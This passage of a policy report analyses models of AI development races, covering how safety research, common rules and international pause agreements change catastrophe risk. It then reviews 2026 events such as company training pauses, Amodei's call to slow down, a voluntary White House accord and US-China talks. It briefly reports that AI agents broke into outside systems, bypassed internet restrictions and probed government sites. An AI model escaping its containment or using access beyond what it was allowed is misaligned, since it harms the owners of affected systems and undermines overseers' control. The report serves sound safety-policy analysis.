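In this model, technical progress can shorten takeoff. If safety research became 25% more productive, the risk at an unchanged speed would fall from 75% to 63%. But speed would be less dangerous, so the racing laboratories would raise their research share to 61%. Takeoff would be about a month shorter, and the risk would fall only to 66%. Krueger similarly warns that partly successful alignment encourages companies to deploy riskier systems.

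The next table shows how the value of a common rule depends on the productivity of safety research.

| Productivity of safety research | Risk in a race | Risk under a common rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × baseline | 89% | 7% | 82 points |
| Baseline | 75% | 6% | 69 points |
| 1.5 × baseline | 59% | 4% | 55 points |
| 2 × baseline | 44% | 4% | 41 points |

Over this range, technical progress and the rule are substitutes, since each removes danger that the other would have removed anyway. If safety research advances fast enough, it needs less extra time. This relationship changes when research produces almost no knowledge. If it produced none, delay would provide no protection, and even a common rule wouldn't slow the laboratories down.

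These numbers depend heavily on Gan's inputs. If the risk at full speed is 25% instead of 75%, a common rule lowers it by 21 percentage points instead of 69. Gan also sets the strength of competition so that racing laboratories choose the 50% research share, and no setting produces that choice when takeoff is shorter than about 13 months. The race results are therefore least reliable for fast takeoffs. The papers all use the same scenario, so their agreement isn't independent evidence.

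They also divide a laboratory's compute, while a funder divides money and people. The race model leaves out the lawyers, researchers and campaigners who would have to get a common rule passed. A finding that laboratories should use a quarter of their compute for safety would not mean that a quarter of grants should go to technical work.

### How long an agreement could last

A rule that applies only to one country's laboratories can backfire if a foreign rival keeps racing. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a cap on the leading country's monthly risk lowers the danger from its own AI but raises the worldwide probability of catastrophe from 80% to 97%, because the cap slows the leader just as its systems become most dangerous and the rival catches up. Limits on research compute that apply throughout takeoff work better, with a worldwide probability of catastrophe of 41%.

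If both countries agree to pause, each has to catch the other cheating in time to respond. In Gan's example, the second country is six months behind but would need 12 months to catch up with a leader that had stopped, because it has been copying much of its progress from the leader. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so a secret project would need less time to close the gap with each passing month, and less than six months after two years. Deterring such a project takes more and more monitoring, until the burden of monitoring exceeds what one of the countries gains from cooperating.

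In the main example, the agreement can last 18.9 months. It can last 25.5 months if both countries carry out the same safety research under inspection, and 31.8 months if monitoring costs half as much. Technical work on cheaper verification could therefore extend the agreement by about 13 months. Cheaper verification would matter even more if the second country had as much compute as the first, because an agreement could not begin at the original cost of monitoring but could at half that cost.

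Safety research also affects whether a threat to restart development is credible. With the risks from Gan's own takeoff scenario, a race would be so dangerous at first that the leader would rather let the other side cheat than restart. About six months of safety research makes the threat credible, but the agreement can then hold only until month 10.4. If full-speed development has a 25% risk instead of 75%, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement fails almost immediately. These results make 18.9 months a poor forecast of how long a treaty would last, but they illustrate how technical research could make a treaty possible or help it survive.

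### The pauses and pledges of 2026

AI companies slowed some of their work in 2026 after their agents broke into outside systems. In August, OpenAI stopped part of its training for two weeks and kept its largest planned reinforcement-learning run on hold until the 28th, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks and halted external cyber evaluations.

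OpenAI went further in late September, pausing all other training of its most capable models, along with evaluations and other uses that involve tools, according to the Press Trust of India in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident it had additional safeguards, the Associated Press reported in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* (2026). It also shelved the October release of a new model, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

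These pauses show that companies will accept some delay after an incident, even without a law. But the August pauses were short. By Gan's figures, a two-week stop at the start of takeoff would lower the probability of catastrophe only from 75% to about 72%, even if all capability compute moved to safety research. The comparison is rough, because the companies paused to fix particular problems. A repair that keeps agents off the internet could reduce the risk more than two weeks of general research would, or much less if the agents find another way out.

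Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for a broader slowdown in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026). Gan cites his argument that slower progress could give researchers another year or two to work on alignment, interpretability and testing. Amodei also thinks safety researchers can achieve much more with current models than they could with those of a few years ago. If so, they would get more done in each month of delay, but competing companies might also feel safer about going faster.

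Amodei proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first on its own, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Evaluators can find dangers and check whether a company keeps its promises, but they don't limit how fast it moves. Coordination within the industry would limit that speed, but a company can't do it alone.

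On 29 September, Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They promised internal safety controls, a team to make sure these work, an external auditor and an independent board committee. The accord is voluntary, sets no penalties and doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. Gan expects it to leave the race unchanged, because each company still gains as much from moving fast as before.

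Audits could still reduce risk by leading companies to spend more on safety. If every laboratory in Gan's model raised safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute, the risk in a race would fall from 75% to 54%. The same spending under a common rule would leave a risk of 4%. The model doesn't measure how well audits work. It also leaves out the possibility that audits would help a government limit speed sooner, if it later decided to, because auditors would already have access to the companies. Competition law might make it hard for companies to set such a limit among themselves.

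By early October, the American government had moved to organise its oversight of AI but not to slow development. President Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI (Associated Press, *Trump vows to never ‘stifle’ AI as leading executives urge caution*, 2026), and on 4 October he chose Jay Clayton to lead a new "Super Intelligence Force" (Gizmodo, *Trump Names National Intelligence Director as New ‘Super Intelligence’ Czar*, 2026). In late September, the United States and China had also agreed to hold talks on advanced AI and open a channel for reporting incidents (Axios, *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The channel could help them respond to an accident, but a verified pause would also require each country to declare its chips and let inspectors into its data centres.
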